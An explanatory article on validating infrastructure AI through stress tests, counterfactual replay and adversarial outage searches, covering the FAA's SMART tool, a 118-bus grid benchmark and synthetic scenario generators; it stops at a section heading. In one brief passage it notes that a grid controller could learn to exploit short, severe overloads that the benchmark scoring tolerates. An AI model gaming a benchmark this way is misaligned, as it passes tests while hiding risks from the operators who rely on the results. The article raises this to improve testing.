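# Validating AI for infrastructure with stress tests, counterfactual simulation and adversarial scenarios

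## AI in infrastructure and three ways to test it

Infrastructure AI advises on, plans or controls the operation of power, water, transport or communications networks. Serious failures of these networks are rare, but they spread quickly and are expensive, so operators want evidence about a new AI system before they rely on it. Validation is the work of producing that evidence. Most of it is done in software models because engineers cannot black out a city to test an AI system, and much of the difficulty is in choosing which situations to simulate.

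*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI is becoming essential to running energy, transport and communications networks, and that as it displaces staff, people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse a decision. It compares this shift to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. The uses that operators have documented so far are more modest than this might suggest.

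### What infrastructure AI does today

The clearest recent case comes from US air traffic management. On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a tool named SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November, it announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 en route traffic centers. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to a national command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart (Ryan, 2026, *FAA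 Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

In electricity, the AI tools in daily use are less directly involved in control. PJM, which operates the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states, uses HyperQ to review applications from power plants that want to connect to the grid. HyperQ checks, for example, whether a developer has shown that it controls the site, and flags possible gaps for staff. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), says the company is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Other utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

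Published cases of AI in the real-time operation of grids and railways are mostly plans. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written with staff of grid, railway and air navigation companies, describes what those companies would like to have. A grid assistant would recommend ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when flows exceed what the lines can safely carry. Engineers now look for these remedies by hand and test each one in a simulation. A railway system would change the speed, route or platform of trains after a disruption. Deutsche Bahn, one of the companies involved, has announced a narrower plan to give passengers better forecasts of delays and connections (n-tv, *Deutsche Bahn will Verspätungsprognosen mit KI verbessern*, 2026). Errors in these forecasts can make passengers miss trains, but a bad rescheduling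 decision can spread delay through a whole network.

Who carries out the decision matters most for testing. When software gives advice, a person carries out the decision. Under supervised action, the software acts, but only with a person's consent or while someone who can stop it watches. Under automatic control, the software acts and people review the result afterwards. Mussi and colleagues outline the whole range for dividing airspace into sectors, from recommendations to full automation, in which supervisors can revise a plan only once it is in force. SMART and HyperQ both give advice.

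When time is short, AI advice can in effect determine what operators do. A grid operator's last time to decide is the deadline minus the time a remedy needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 15:20 and the remedy takes 12 minutes, someone must start it by 15:08. A recommendation that appears at 15:06 leaves two minutes to check it, so most operators will probably follow it.

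### Why ordinary test data are not enough

The usual way to test a machine-learning model is to hold back part of the historical data and score the model's predictions against it. This works reasonably well for a demand forecast but badly for a system whose output changes what happens on the network.

The record contains few serious failures. If a certain kind of event happens at random once every ten years on average, a one-year record has about a 90% chance of missing it, and even a ten-year record misses it more than a third of the time. Operators also work to prevent failures, so the record mostly shows how the network behaves under skilled human control, and a new system may run it differently.

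If an assistant reroutes power at 14:00, the flows at 14:05 will differ from those in the record, so the historical data no longer show what would come next. The same problem affects claims of benefit. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in its first weeks and with saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. Those savings must rest on an estimate of how the flights would have gone on their original routes. They also describe the tool's performance on ordinary days, while a safety case must also cover unusual ones.

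In a 9 October letter published by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during system outages. A live trial tests only the conditions that occur while it runs. The FAA cannot create thunderstorms over Washington for a trial, and cutting the data feeds there would be reckless. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would precede national use, but the FAA announced the expansion after 50 days, and its announcement did not address their questions about testing. The agency may well have run such tests without publishing them. Either way, evidence on storms and lost data would have to come largely from simulation.

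### The parts of a simulated test

The system under test is the AI system that the testers are validating, together with any safeguards and human steps they include. What they include can decide the result. If a test of SMART left out the specialists and local managers, it might fail the tool for recommendations that any of them would have rejected. A test with a simulated manager who catches every mistake would pass a tool that relies on managers being more vigilant than they really are. The lawmakers' letter cites research on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked. Mussi and colleagues describe how this could happen on a power grid, where an operator who trusts the AI too much in an emergency may skip the manual step that would have stopped a cascade of outages.

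The system under test runs in a simulator, which is a software model of the network and its surroundings. A scenario is one test case, with a starting state and everything that happens to the network over the simulated period. A disturbance is any change in a scenario that is outside the system's control, such as a line outage, a surge in demand or a faulty sensor.

Testers also need to compare the system with a baseline, meaning the existing rule, software or human practice. Some scenarios would defeat any operator, and without a baseline, testers can't distinguish failures in those scenarios from failures that a competent operator would have avoided.

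### The N-1 rule

Grid engineers were testing against imagined failures long before AI. Their standard N-1 rule requires a network of N elements (lines, transformers, generators) to keep working within its limits after the loss of any one of them, which engineers call a contingency. Planning software takes a model of the present or forecast network, removes one element, recalculates the flows and checks them against the limits, then puts the element back and repeats the test with the next. For example, three identical lines might carry 900 megawatts (MW) to a city, 300 MW each, with a limit of 500 MW per line. If one fails, its share moves to the other two almost at once, and each then carries 450 MW, so the network passes. If the total were 1,100 MW, the same loss would put 550 MW on each remaining line, so the operator would have to either reduce the transfer beforehand or have a remedy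 ready that works before the lines overheat.

Mussi and colleagues give the general form as N-k, the loss of up to k elements, and note that k is typically 1. One reason is the number of combinations to check. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The basic N-1 check also considers the network at only one moment. It tests whether the network survives a loss, but not what a decision-maker does next or whether that response exposes the network to the following loss. Once an AI system is making or suggesting moves, the order of events and the system's own actions need testing too.

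### One outage, three tests

Suppose the three lines are A, B and C, and line A failed at 14:00 on a recorded afternoon. B and C then carried 450 MW each without failing. But the wind was rising, and by 15:00 the transfer would have reached 1,050 MW, or 525 MW per line, which is over the limit. The operator on duty told the wind farms to cut 100 MW, which brought B and C to 475 MW each. An AI assistant would have recommended switching in D, an old idle line that can carry 150 MW. B and C would then have carried 450 MW each, with no wind power lost. This invented example is smaller than a common research benchmark, which has 118 buses (the points where lines meet), and its flows divide more neatly than real ones do, but it is enough to show how the methods differ.

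In a synthetic stress test, the testers make the day's conditions harsher. They keep the outage, raise the transfer to 1,200 MW and add a heatwave that lowers the limits of B and C to 450 MW. The remaining lines can now carry 1,050 MW between them, so switching in D is no longer enough and the wind farms must also cut 150 MW. An assistant that recommends only switching in D fails. The test shows whether the system copes with a particular set of conditions worse than those on record. By raising the heat and the transfer in steps, the testers can find roughly where it stops coping, but they will not learn about hazards they did not think to vary.

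A counterfactual simulation replays the same afternoon with the assistant's decision in place of the operator's, to estimate what difference the assistant would have made. The outage, the wind and the demand stay the same. The simulator recalculates the flows from the moment of the decision, because the record holds only what followed from the operator's choice. In the simulation, the assistant's decision does better, with less load on B and C and 100 MW more wind power. This result covers only one afternoon and depends on how accurately the simulator models events that nobody observed. Replaying the decisions of an assistant already in service also requires a log of the data it received. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why.

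In an adversarial search, an algorithm tries different outage sequences and keeps those that bring the assistant closer to failure, to find out whether any permitted sequence defeats the system. The first sequence it finds may reveal little about the assistant, because losing A and then B badly overloads line C whoever is in charge. Comparison with the baseline reveals a more useful case, in which A fails, the assistant moves 150 MW onto D, and D then fails shortly after 15:00. The load on B and C jumps to 525 MW each. Under the operator's plan, losing D changes nothing because D is idle. If D fails before A, the assistant has no spare line to suggest and can still ask for less wind. Finding no failure is weaker evidence than finding one, because a better search might have succeeded.

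The assistant does better than the operator in the replay, but the search finds a weakness in the assistant's plan that the operator's plan did not have. Both results are correct, and whether the extra wind power is worth the risk depends on how likely D is to fail in that window. None of the three methods provides that probability by itself.

### The order of the work

A validation pipeline is the ordered set of tests, each with a pass condition, that a system goes through before release and again after each change. Laid out in full, it would run as follows:

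1. Define failure, the system under test and the baseline.
2. Build the simulator and check its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the real network that matters to the test.
3. Run synthetic stress tests.
4. Replay recorded events with one thing changed.
5. Search for scenarios that cause failure, including cases where the measurements reaching the system are wrong.
6. Test again on scenarios that the developers have never seen.
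7. Estimate how often the system will fail, and measure how much of the range of possible conditions the tests have exercised.
8. Decide on release, subject to legal and official requirements.

Stress tests come early because they are simple to set up and catch crude faults before a long adversarial search begins. The adversarial search comes after the simulator has been checked, because a search algorithm exploits any weakness it can reach, including errors in the simulator. In an unchecked simulator, it may return many failures that could never happen on the real network.

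No standard pipeline combines all three methods, and the available evidence comes from partial examples. One of the broader examples is the European research project AI4REALNET. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report published on the EU's research portal and covering the year to September 2025, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The project uses open simulators for power grids, railways and air traffic, and adds programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well an AI system recovers. It also provides for tests that involve human operators, which many simulation studies leave out. Twelve scenarios are few for three kinds of network, though each may cover many simulated runs.

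AI4REALNET is a research project and does not run a network of its own. SMART is already going into use across the United States. On 24 November, Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that House Democrats were asking for details of SMART's safety testing.

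## Defining failure and building the simulator

No test can show that an AI system is "safe and useful", because no result would contradict so loose a claim. A test team has to replace it with a claim that can turn out to be false. That means naming the operating conditions it covers, the event that counts as failure, the lesser harms to measure, the baseline and the pass mark. For the assistant on the three-line grid, the claim might be:

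> With up to 1,050 MW flowing to the city and any one line out of service, no customer loses power and no line stays above its limit for more than 15 minutes. The assistant wastes no more wind power than the operators would have. It meets both requirements in at least 995 of 1,000 simulated afternoons.

Specifying 1,050 MW avoids a later argument about whether a failure at 1,200 MW was realistic. The definition allows 15 minutes because lines tolerate a short overload, and a stricter rule would count many harmless events as failures. Without the sentence about wind, an assistant could avoid most overloads by keeping the wind farms shut down. The team also has to set the 995 figure before the first run, because afterwards everyone will know what the system can reach.

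### What counts as failure

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests collision-avoidance software for ships and uses the standard definitions from reliability engineering. A failure is the event in which an item loses the ability to perform a required function. A fault is the state that follows, and a failure mode is a description of how the fault shows itself.

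A team testing infrastructure AI has to decide whether it is counting failures of a single component or of the whole system. A power network fails when customers lose power, while the AI assistant advising its operators fails when its advice is late, missing or unsafe. If lines A and B both go out, the network fails through no fault of the assistant. If the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action and the operator refuses, the assistant has failed even though customers keep their power. A team that counts only blackouts will miss this second kind of failure until an operator is too busy to check the advice and follows it.

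Sitorus and colleagues also separate testing from verification. Testing checks whether a system behaves as required in a chosen set of cases, while verification proves that it does so in every permitted case. Verification is rarely practical for a large network with software whose workings are hidden or too complex to analyse, so most claims rest on tests. Sitorus and colleagues give two grounds for calling a system safe, either that a limited search found no failure or that the estimated probability of failure is below an agreed threshold. A team that relies on a search should state how it searched and for how long.

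Air traffic control already has a standard that human trainees must pass. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) base their assessment of AI agents on the regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers, and expert instructors help judge the agents. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists what the assessment covers. The agent must keep aircraft far enough apart, and its plan should prevent later conflicts as well as the present one. Aircraft should enter the next sector in good order, and the agent should use standard phrases and reason coherently.

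*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that human trainees typically need five months of full-time instruction to complete the course, and that completing it only admits them to advanced training. Passing it therefore doesn't show that an AI agent can handle live traffic. Examiners can also assume some abilities in a person, such as noticing when a situation makes no sense. Software might pass the same exercises and then fail where no trainee would, so the course is better for setting a minimum standard than for proving safety.

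### What AI4REALNET measures

According to AI4REALNET's progress report on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's test protocol has 62 indicators. They cover technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human work. The human side includes workload, trust and the experience of using the tool.

The harms to count differ by sector. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes two uses of AI for each sector, and the aims of each use suggest what to measure. The grid assistant, for example, should warn operators about congestion and give a confidence level with each warning, without sending too many. A test team could count the overloads it missed, the unnecessary warnings it sent and the renewable energy it wasted. An earlier grid competition similarly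 scored AI agents partly on how well they raised an alarm when they could not solve a problem.

On the railway, the aim is to keep passenger delays low. Passenger-minutes would be a better unit than train-minutes, because delaying a full commuter train does more harm than delaying an empty one. In air traffic, one assistant divides the airspace to balance controllers' workloads, which a team could measure by the gap between the busiest and quietest sectors. Another reroutes flights around areas the military has activated, and the natural measure is the extra distance flown.

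AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* provides for two validation campaigns. In May 2026, the project's list of public results on CORDIS included the protocol but no report from either campaign. The campaigns may not be finished. In a February 2026 presentation (*AINETUS*), Bessa, the project's coordinator, planned to integrate the software components in April 2026 and make the last release in March 2027, when the project ends. AI4REALNET also planned three public competitions for 2026, one per sector (AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*), and the one for power grids already has published scores.

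### The 118-bus benchmark

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), who entered a controller in that competition, describe its benchmark in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. The benchmark network has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. It is much smaller than the French grid, which has more than 10,000 lines, but still much too large for anyone to check every combination of actions.

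Each scenario lasts one week in five-minute steps, which makes 2,016 decisions. At every step, the controller receives the flows, the state of the lines, the announced outages and a forecast for the next hour. It can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation, change the output of generators, turn down wind and solar power, and use storage. The rules let it rearrange at most one substation and switch at most one line per step in each of three regions, and it must then wait three steps before changing the same equipment again.

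The overload rule uses a line's loading, which is its current divided by its limit. If loading stays above 100% for more than three steps in a row, the line trips, or disconnects. Above 200%, it trips immediately. On the three-line grid, losing line A with 1,050 MW flowing puts B and C at 105% each. If that happens at 15:00 and nobody acts, both lines stay connected at 15:00, 15:05 and 15:10, then trip at 15:15.

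The benchmark gives a line at 199% of its limit the same three steps as a line at 101%. How long a real line can withstand an overload depends on how much it heats up. Heat production grows with the square of the current, so the line at 199% produces nearly four times as much heat as the one at 101%. A controller could learn to rely on short, severe overloads that would damage a real line.

The controller completes a scenario if it keeps the network running for the whole week. The scenario ends early if the simulator cannot calculate a workable state for the network, or if the controller asks for changes that the generators cannot deliver. The score for each scenario is

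score = 0.8 × operation + 0.2 × low-carbon

where both parts run from −100 to 100. The low-carbon part rises with the share of available renewable energy that the network uses. The operation part falls as costs rise, including energy losses, the cost of adjusting generators and the cost of a blackout. It is −100 for an immediate failure and 0 for doing nothing. It reaches 80 for a controller that only reconnects lines, on an imaginary version of the network where overloaded lines never trip.

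#### Why the score can fall while completions rise

In the competition's validation phase, the controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios and scored 72.93. In the final test, on 208 new scenarios, it completed 189 but scored 64.39. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not isolated the cause of the lower score, but several are possible under the scoring formula.

Suppose a controller completes eight weeks out of ten, and each completed week scores 80 for operation and 90 for low-carbon, or 82 overall. If each lost week scores −20, the average is 61.6. A more cautious version completes nine weeks by running expensive generators and turning down wind farms. Each completed week then scores 60 for operation and 70 for low-carbon, or 62 overall, and the average is 53.8.

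The new scenarios could also explain the drop. Doing nothing earns an operation score of 0, so the same performance may earn fewer points in weeks when doing nothing is less costly.

A team deciding on release should assess lost weeks and costs separately, because in a single weighted score, savings in ordinary weeks can offset a blackout. The team can first set a pass mark for lost weeks, then compare costs only among the systems that meet it.

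#### What the benchmark's results are compared with

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also ran their controller against three simple alternatives on 764 scenarios of their own.

| Controller | Completed scenarios, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues' full controller | 706 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| An existing optimisation program on its own | 70 |

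Doing nothing beats the other two baselines, partly because of how the benchmark creates outages, which also explains part of the full controller's success. None of the three baselines represents a trained operator with the tools of a modern control room, so a large lead over them is little evidence of an improvement on current practice.

The competition ranks its entries but doesn't determine whether any of them is good enough to use. Losing 19 weeks out of 208 would be intolerable on a real grid, but the benchmark is far harsher than normal service because it schedules an unannounced outage about every 32 hours in each region. Only 22 of the 186 lines are exposed to these outages. The result therefore doesn't measure the failure rate in real operation, and it provides no evidence about sudden outages on the other 164 lines.

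### What the simulator contains

A simulator of this kind needs a model of the network's physics, the equipment's limits and protection rules, and time series of demand, weather and disturbances. It also needs an interface that determines what the AI can see and do. Teams can easily neglect this interface. If the simulator gives the AI perfect measurements every five minutes but the real control room's data has gaps and delays, the test is easier than the real job. If the system under test includes a human operator, the simulator needs either a real person at a screen or a model of one.

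Often no single company has all the parts needed to build the simulator. Sitorus and colleagues use co-simulation, which links separately built models. Each model runs on its own and exchanges inputs and outputs with the others only at set times. This lets a supplier provide a working model of its equipment without revealing its designs. However, a disturbance that begins and ends between two exchanges may never reach the other models.

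### How much detail a grid simulator needs

The simplest grid model in common use is DC power flow. Despite the name, engineers use it for ordinary alternating-current grids. It treats the flow of power on a line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle (the timing of the voltage wave) between the two ends:

flow = (angle at one end − angle at the other) / reactance

Reactance is a fixed electrical property of the line. Because the equation is linear, the effect of an outage is easy to calculate. Each remaining line takes a fixed share of the power the lost line carried. In the earlier N-1 example, that share was one half.

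DC power flow ignores losses, changes in voltage and reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy but still uses line capacity. Full AC power flow includes all three, which can change whether a line passes the test. For example, the DC model puts a line that carries 450 MW and can carry 500 MW at normal voltage at 90% of its limit. Suppose the line also carries 200 units of reactive power and the voltage is 5% below normal. The combined load is √(450² + 200²), or about 492. At the lower voltage, that load needs as much current as a load of 518 would at normal voltage, so the AC model puts the line at 104% of its limit.

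AC power flow still calculates only steady states. It shows where the network would settle after a change, but not whether it would get there. Dynamic simulation advances in steps of milliseconds and shows whether generators fall out of step with one another or the grid's frequency drops too far. Electromagnetic transient simulation calculates the voltage and current waves, often in steps of tens of microseconds. Engineers need it for some of the fast interactions between the electronic controls of wind farms, solar plants and batteries. At 50 microseconds a step, one week would take about 12 billion steps, so they simulate only selected seconds this way.

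| Type of model | Failures it can show | Failures it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| DC power flow | Overloads caused by power moving to other lines | Low voltage, overloads caused by reactive power, instability |
| AC power flow | Overloads, voltages outside their limits, conditions with no steady state | Anything that goes wrong on the way from one steady state to the next |
| Dynamic simulation | Generators falling out of step, large drops in frequency | Very fast interactions between electronic controls |
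| Electromagnetic transient simulation | Fast control interactions, distorted waves, wrongly triggered protection | Slow problems that build up over hours, because long runs are impractical |

The definition of failure determines which model the team needs. AC power flow is enough for a claim about lines that stay overloaded for 15 minutes. A claim that the AI never causes a blackout also covers instability, so the team must either narrow the claim or add dynamic simulations of the riskiest moments.

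In the 118-bus benchmark, AC power flow also helps determine when a scenario has failed. Of the full controller's 58 lost scenarios, 51 ended because the simulator reported a failure, such as finding no solution to the power-flow equations. Failure to find a solution often means that voltage would collapse on a real grid, but it can also mean that the solver missed a solution that exists. A team should check a sample of these cases with another solver or a dynamic model before counting them all as blackouts.

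Some tests of AI use simpler grid models. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that carry out grid studies, lists AC power flow as a future extension, so an agent could do well on it by proposing a remedy that would leave part of a real network with too little voltage.

Other tools combine the levels. The controller from Krame Kadurha and colleagues uses the DC equations to find promising actions, then tests them with AC power flow before it acts. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based advice tools in a transmission operator's control room, suggests remedies for congestion up to 24 hours ahead and includes an AC calculation as a validation step. Checking one proposed remedy with an AC calculation does not show how often the tool's advice is wrong. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*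 that GridOptions still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability.

The limits of individual generators matter as well as electrical detail. The optimisation program that completed just 70 scenarios on its own relies on DC power flow, but 485 of its 694 failures came from requesting changes that generators could not make. It plans for each bus as a whole, while the limits on how fast output can change apply to individual generators. The program was still valuable inside the full controller, which simulates its proposals before using them. Without the program, the controller completed 631 scenarios instead of 706.

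### Simulators for railways and air traffic

The 118-bus benchmark runs on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. AI4REALNET uses Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

Flatland represents a railway as a flat grid of cells, with rules for which neighbouring cells a train can enter. Time moves in equal steps, and each train takes one action per step. The software can generate track layouts and train services, and it can imitate breakdowns by stopping trains at random for several steps. This is enough to show one late train delaying others, or two trains blocking each other on a single track. But a grid of cells is a poor guide to braking distances or signal faults. Real networks are also much larger. Mussi and colleagues report in their position paper that the Swiss Federal Railways network alone has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals.

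BlueSky, which TU Delft has led since 2013, simulates aircraft in flight. It includes aircraft performance models and a worldwide navigation database, and can also use a standard data set covering 295 aircraft types. Users can replace parts such as the autopilot or the conflict detection method. These features suit tests of whether aircraft stay far enough apart. A controller's workload is harder to simulate because it depends on the person as well as the traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* describes a simulated airspace that addresses this by involving qualified controllers, who can watch AI agents handle traffic, question them, step in and replay what happened.

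### Checking the simulator itself

The most direct check is to give the simulator the starting state of a recorded event and compare its prediction with what happened. Suppose it predicts 450 MW each on lines B and C after the loss of line A, but the recorded flows were 480 and 420 MW. The simulator got the total right but divided it incorrectly between the lines, so the model probably has the wrong reactance for at least one of them. Engineers correct the model and then test it on an outage they did not use for the correction. If they adjust it to fit every event they have, a good match does not show that it can predict new ones.

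On 10 August 1996, a large blackout hit western North America after power swings grew until the grid broke apart. When engineers re-ran the event with their standard planning models, the simulated swings died away, as they would on a stable grid. The engineers had to revise the models before they could reproduce the event. Because such events are rare, a simulator can match most records closely and still be wrong about the extreme conditions where the AI most needs testing.

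Where records are lacking, the team can run a sensitivity check, which means changing an uncertain input within its plausible range and seeing whether the conclusion changes. In the three-line example, the operator's plan put 475 MW on each of B and C, and the assistant's plan put 450 MW on each, against a limit of 500 MW. If the true limit were 5% lower, the operator's plan would have no margin, while the assistant's would still have 25 MW. The assistant's plan would still leave more room, but the team could no longer conclude that both plans are comfortably safe. It should either measure the limit more precisely or report that question as open.

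The team should then write down what the simulator is fit for. For the 118-bus benchmark, a fair statement would cover lasting overloads and steady-state voltage problems on one network, in five-minute steps. It would exclude instability, damage from short overloads and sudden outages on most lines. Krame Kadurha and colleagues are similarly careful about their results, which come from one network and one method of creating outages.

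Published measurements of the gap between these simulators and real operation are hard to find. In a 2024 position paper, Mussi and colleagues call the grid competition environments calibrated but give no error figures. One of the paper's two grid use cases is about moving an assistant from simulation to a real control room, where data are noisy or missing, so the project team clearly expects a gap. Carvell and colleagues write that academic versions of air traffic control are often simpler than the real job, which is one reason they turned to the trainee course.

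Even two installations of the same simulator can behave differently. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran their controller on their own computers, where it updated its estimates of how power would move each time the network's layout changed. On the competition's platform, it kept its estimates from the start of the week because it took them from a copy of the network that never advanced. The controller completed 92% of scenarios locally, against 88% and 91% in the two competition phases. The scenarios also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the software caused. Running the same scenario with the same random seed on both installations, and comparing the power flows step by step, would expose such a difference before it affected any scores.

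## Generating synthetic stress tests

Once a team has defined failure and checked its simulator, it can build synthetic stress tests, which use conditions harsher or rarer than those on record. The team chooses which variables to stress, models how they move together, generates cases and discards the impossible ones. It then labels each remaining case with a severity and an estimated likelihood.

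### Choosing what to stress

The first variables to stress come from the claim being tested. The assistant on the three-line grid has to keep lines within their limits and customers supplied, so its variables include demand, line limits, wind output and line outages. Each can cause stress in more than one way. *Weather and climate change risks in a highly renewable UK energy system*, a Met Office literature review, lists five kinds of weather stress: winter peaks in the demand that renewables cannot meet, sudden swings in winter wind power, surplus solar power in summer, summer spells of little wind, and sudden swings in solar power. Tests that cover only high demand would miss the solar surplus.

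Habit can also narrow the list. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), grid operators have traditionally concentrated on hot summer days with heavy air conditioning, and now also need to model severe storms and wildfires. A storm may disable several lines while demand is ordinary. An assistant could pass every heatwave test without having to manage two outages at once.

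### Why the variables must move together

The simplest design raises one variable at a time and leaves the others at normal levels. On the three-line grid, this gives false reassurance. With 900 MW flowing and line A out, lines B and C carry 450 MW each against a limit of 500 MW. If the flow rises by 10%, they carry 495 MW each and pass. If heat instead lowers their limits to 450 MW, they still pass, with no margin. A real heatwave raises the flow and lowers the limits together, which puts 495 MW on lines that can carry 450 MW.

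Treating variables as independent also distorts the likelihood of their combinations. *Storage as a Transmission Asset (SATA) for Large-Load Congestion Relief* (2026), a planning study, draws each generator's availability at random, independently of the others. This is reasonable when power plants break down for unrelated reasons, but a severe freeze can disable several for the same reason. If each of two plants is out of service 5% of the time, independent draws put both out 0.25% of the time. If each plant's outage rate rises to 50% during a freeze, both are out 25% of that time, a hundred times as often, just when demand for heating peaks. In February 2021, cold weather in Texas disabled power plants and gas supplies while demand soared.

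Standard test environments can miss failures that occur together. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on the Grid2Op simulator. It combines realistic demand and generation series with planned maintenance and, on some grids, unforeseen events that disconnect a random line. A real storm is more likely to hit several neighbouring lines within a few hours.

### Four sources of cases

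**Historical days** keep the real combinations of temperature, wind and demand. DAFNI (2025), a UK computing platform for infrastructure research, describes hourly series of demand, wind power and solar power for all European countries from 1940 to 2023. The series are based on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. A team could use such data to ask how today's grid would cope with the winter of 1962–63. But scaling one variable alone breaks the real combinations. For example, multiplying only a mild day's demand by 1.2 pairs heatwave demand with mild-day line limits.

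One way to generate a stress test is to alter a past storm in a weather model. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Because the model calculates the whole storm, its winds and temperatures are consistent with each other. The method can show that such a storm is plausible, but not how likely it is.

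**Expert-written extremes** can include events that no record contains, such as a wildfire that closes a transmission corridor while a parallel line is down for maintenance. However, experts tend to write variations on disasters they remember, and they estimate likelihoods by judgement. CEDA's *Adverse Weather Scenarios for Future Electricity Systems* (2021), a dataset from a British project, combines expert choices with weather data to cover long adverse spells and rapid swings in wind. The Met Office paid particular attention to low wind combined with cold or heat, because supply then falls as demand rises. The long events range from 1-in-2-year to 1-in-100-year severity at several levels of global warming, according to New Power's *New UK weather dataset allows organisations to improve modelling of extreme events*.

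**Statistical models of joint extremes** learn from historical data how variables move together, then generate new combinations. *Extreme Scenario Characterization for High Renewable Energy Penetrated Power Systems* (2025) describes a model that treats the data as a mixture of overlapping bell curves. It samples harsh cases more often than they would occur and ranks each by an index that combines power shortages with power fluctuations. Oversampling need not distort the likelihoods if the team weights the cases to compensate, counting one that comes up ten times too often as a tenth of a case. The model is weakest at the far end of the distribution, where it extrapolates from very few events.

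Outages are harder to model because public records rarely show which lines failed. A US data set, EAGLE-I, records the number of customers without power in each county every 15 minutes. *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) presents a method for inferring line outages from such regional losses. It tries sets of line outages, calculates the least demand the grid would have to drop in each case, and compares the results with the recorded pattern. Many sets match almost equally well, so the method returns a list ranked by closeness of match. Having multiple plausible sets is an advantage for stress testing, because an assistant should cope with any of them.

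**Learned generative models** also learn joint patterns from data, but can produce far more complex cases, including whole networks.

### A generator that learns which grids work

In *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce a grid's layout, the electrical properties of its lines, and the demand at each bus over time. Even if each part looks realistic, the combination may have no AC power-flow solution.

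The generator uses diffusion, a method also common in image generation. It learns to remove noise from training examples and can then turn pure noise into new examples. It produces the layout first, then lines that suit the layout, then demand that suits both.

In a second phase of training, an AC simulation graded the generator's output. Half of the grade depended on whether a power-flow solution existed. The other half was a feasibility score:

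score = exp(−0.00001 × total violation)

The total adds up every breach of a voltage, line or generator limit, so a case with no breaches scores 1.

For each of four test networks, Xiao and colleagues made 2,000 training examples by randomly rewiring the original and slightly changing its lines. They ran these with hourly demand data from a Pittsburgh utility. They also compared the finished generator with this "random-walk" method. The results are averages over 100 cases.

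| Test network | AC solution exists: trained generator | AC solution exists: random walk | Feasibility score: trained generator | Feasibility score: random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus transmission | 98.6% | 88.5% | 0.934 | 0.662 |
| 36-bus distribution | 94.5% | 81.3% | 0.912 | 0.696 |
| 118-bus transmission | 92.8% | 78.6% | 0.876 | 0.604 |
| 123-bus distribution | 100% | 100% | 0.581 | 0.315 |

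Xiao and colleagues also removed one line at a time from the transmission grids. On the 14-bus grids, a solution still existed after 76.8% of these outages with the trained generator and 48.9% with the random walk. On the 118-bus grids, the figures were 68.5% and 41.3%. The grading accounted for much of the difference. Without it, only 86.5% of the 14-bus cases had a solution before any line was removed.

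Every 123-bus case had a solution, but the low scores mean that many broke operating limits. Even a high score does not rule out breaches, because violations totaling 10,000 still give a score of 0.90. A team using such a generator should do its own check of each case against the limits.

In the load-stress test, Xiao and colleagues multiplied demand on the 14-bus grids by a rising factor. At each level, they disconnected demand at the busiest buses until a power-flow solution existed. The random-walk grids needed cuts before demand had doubled. The trained generator's grids behaved much like the original up to about 3.5 times normal demand, then needed gradually larger cuts. A team that tested an assistant on the random-walk grids could blame the assistant for blackouts caused by badly built networks. Xiao and colleagues checked only whether a solution existed, so lines may have been overloaded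 well before demand reached 3.5 times normal. They also compared the grids without an AI system operating them.

### Rejecting cases and labelling the rest

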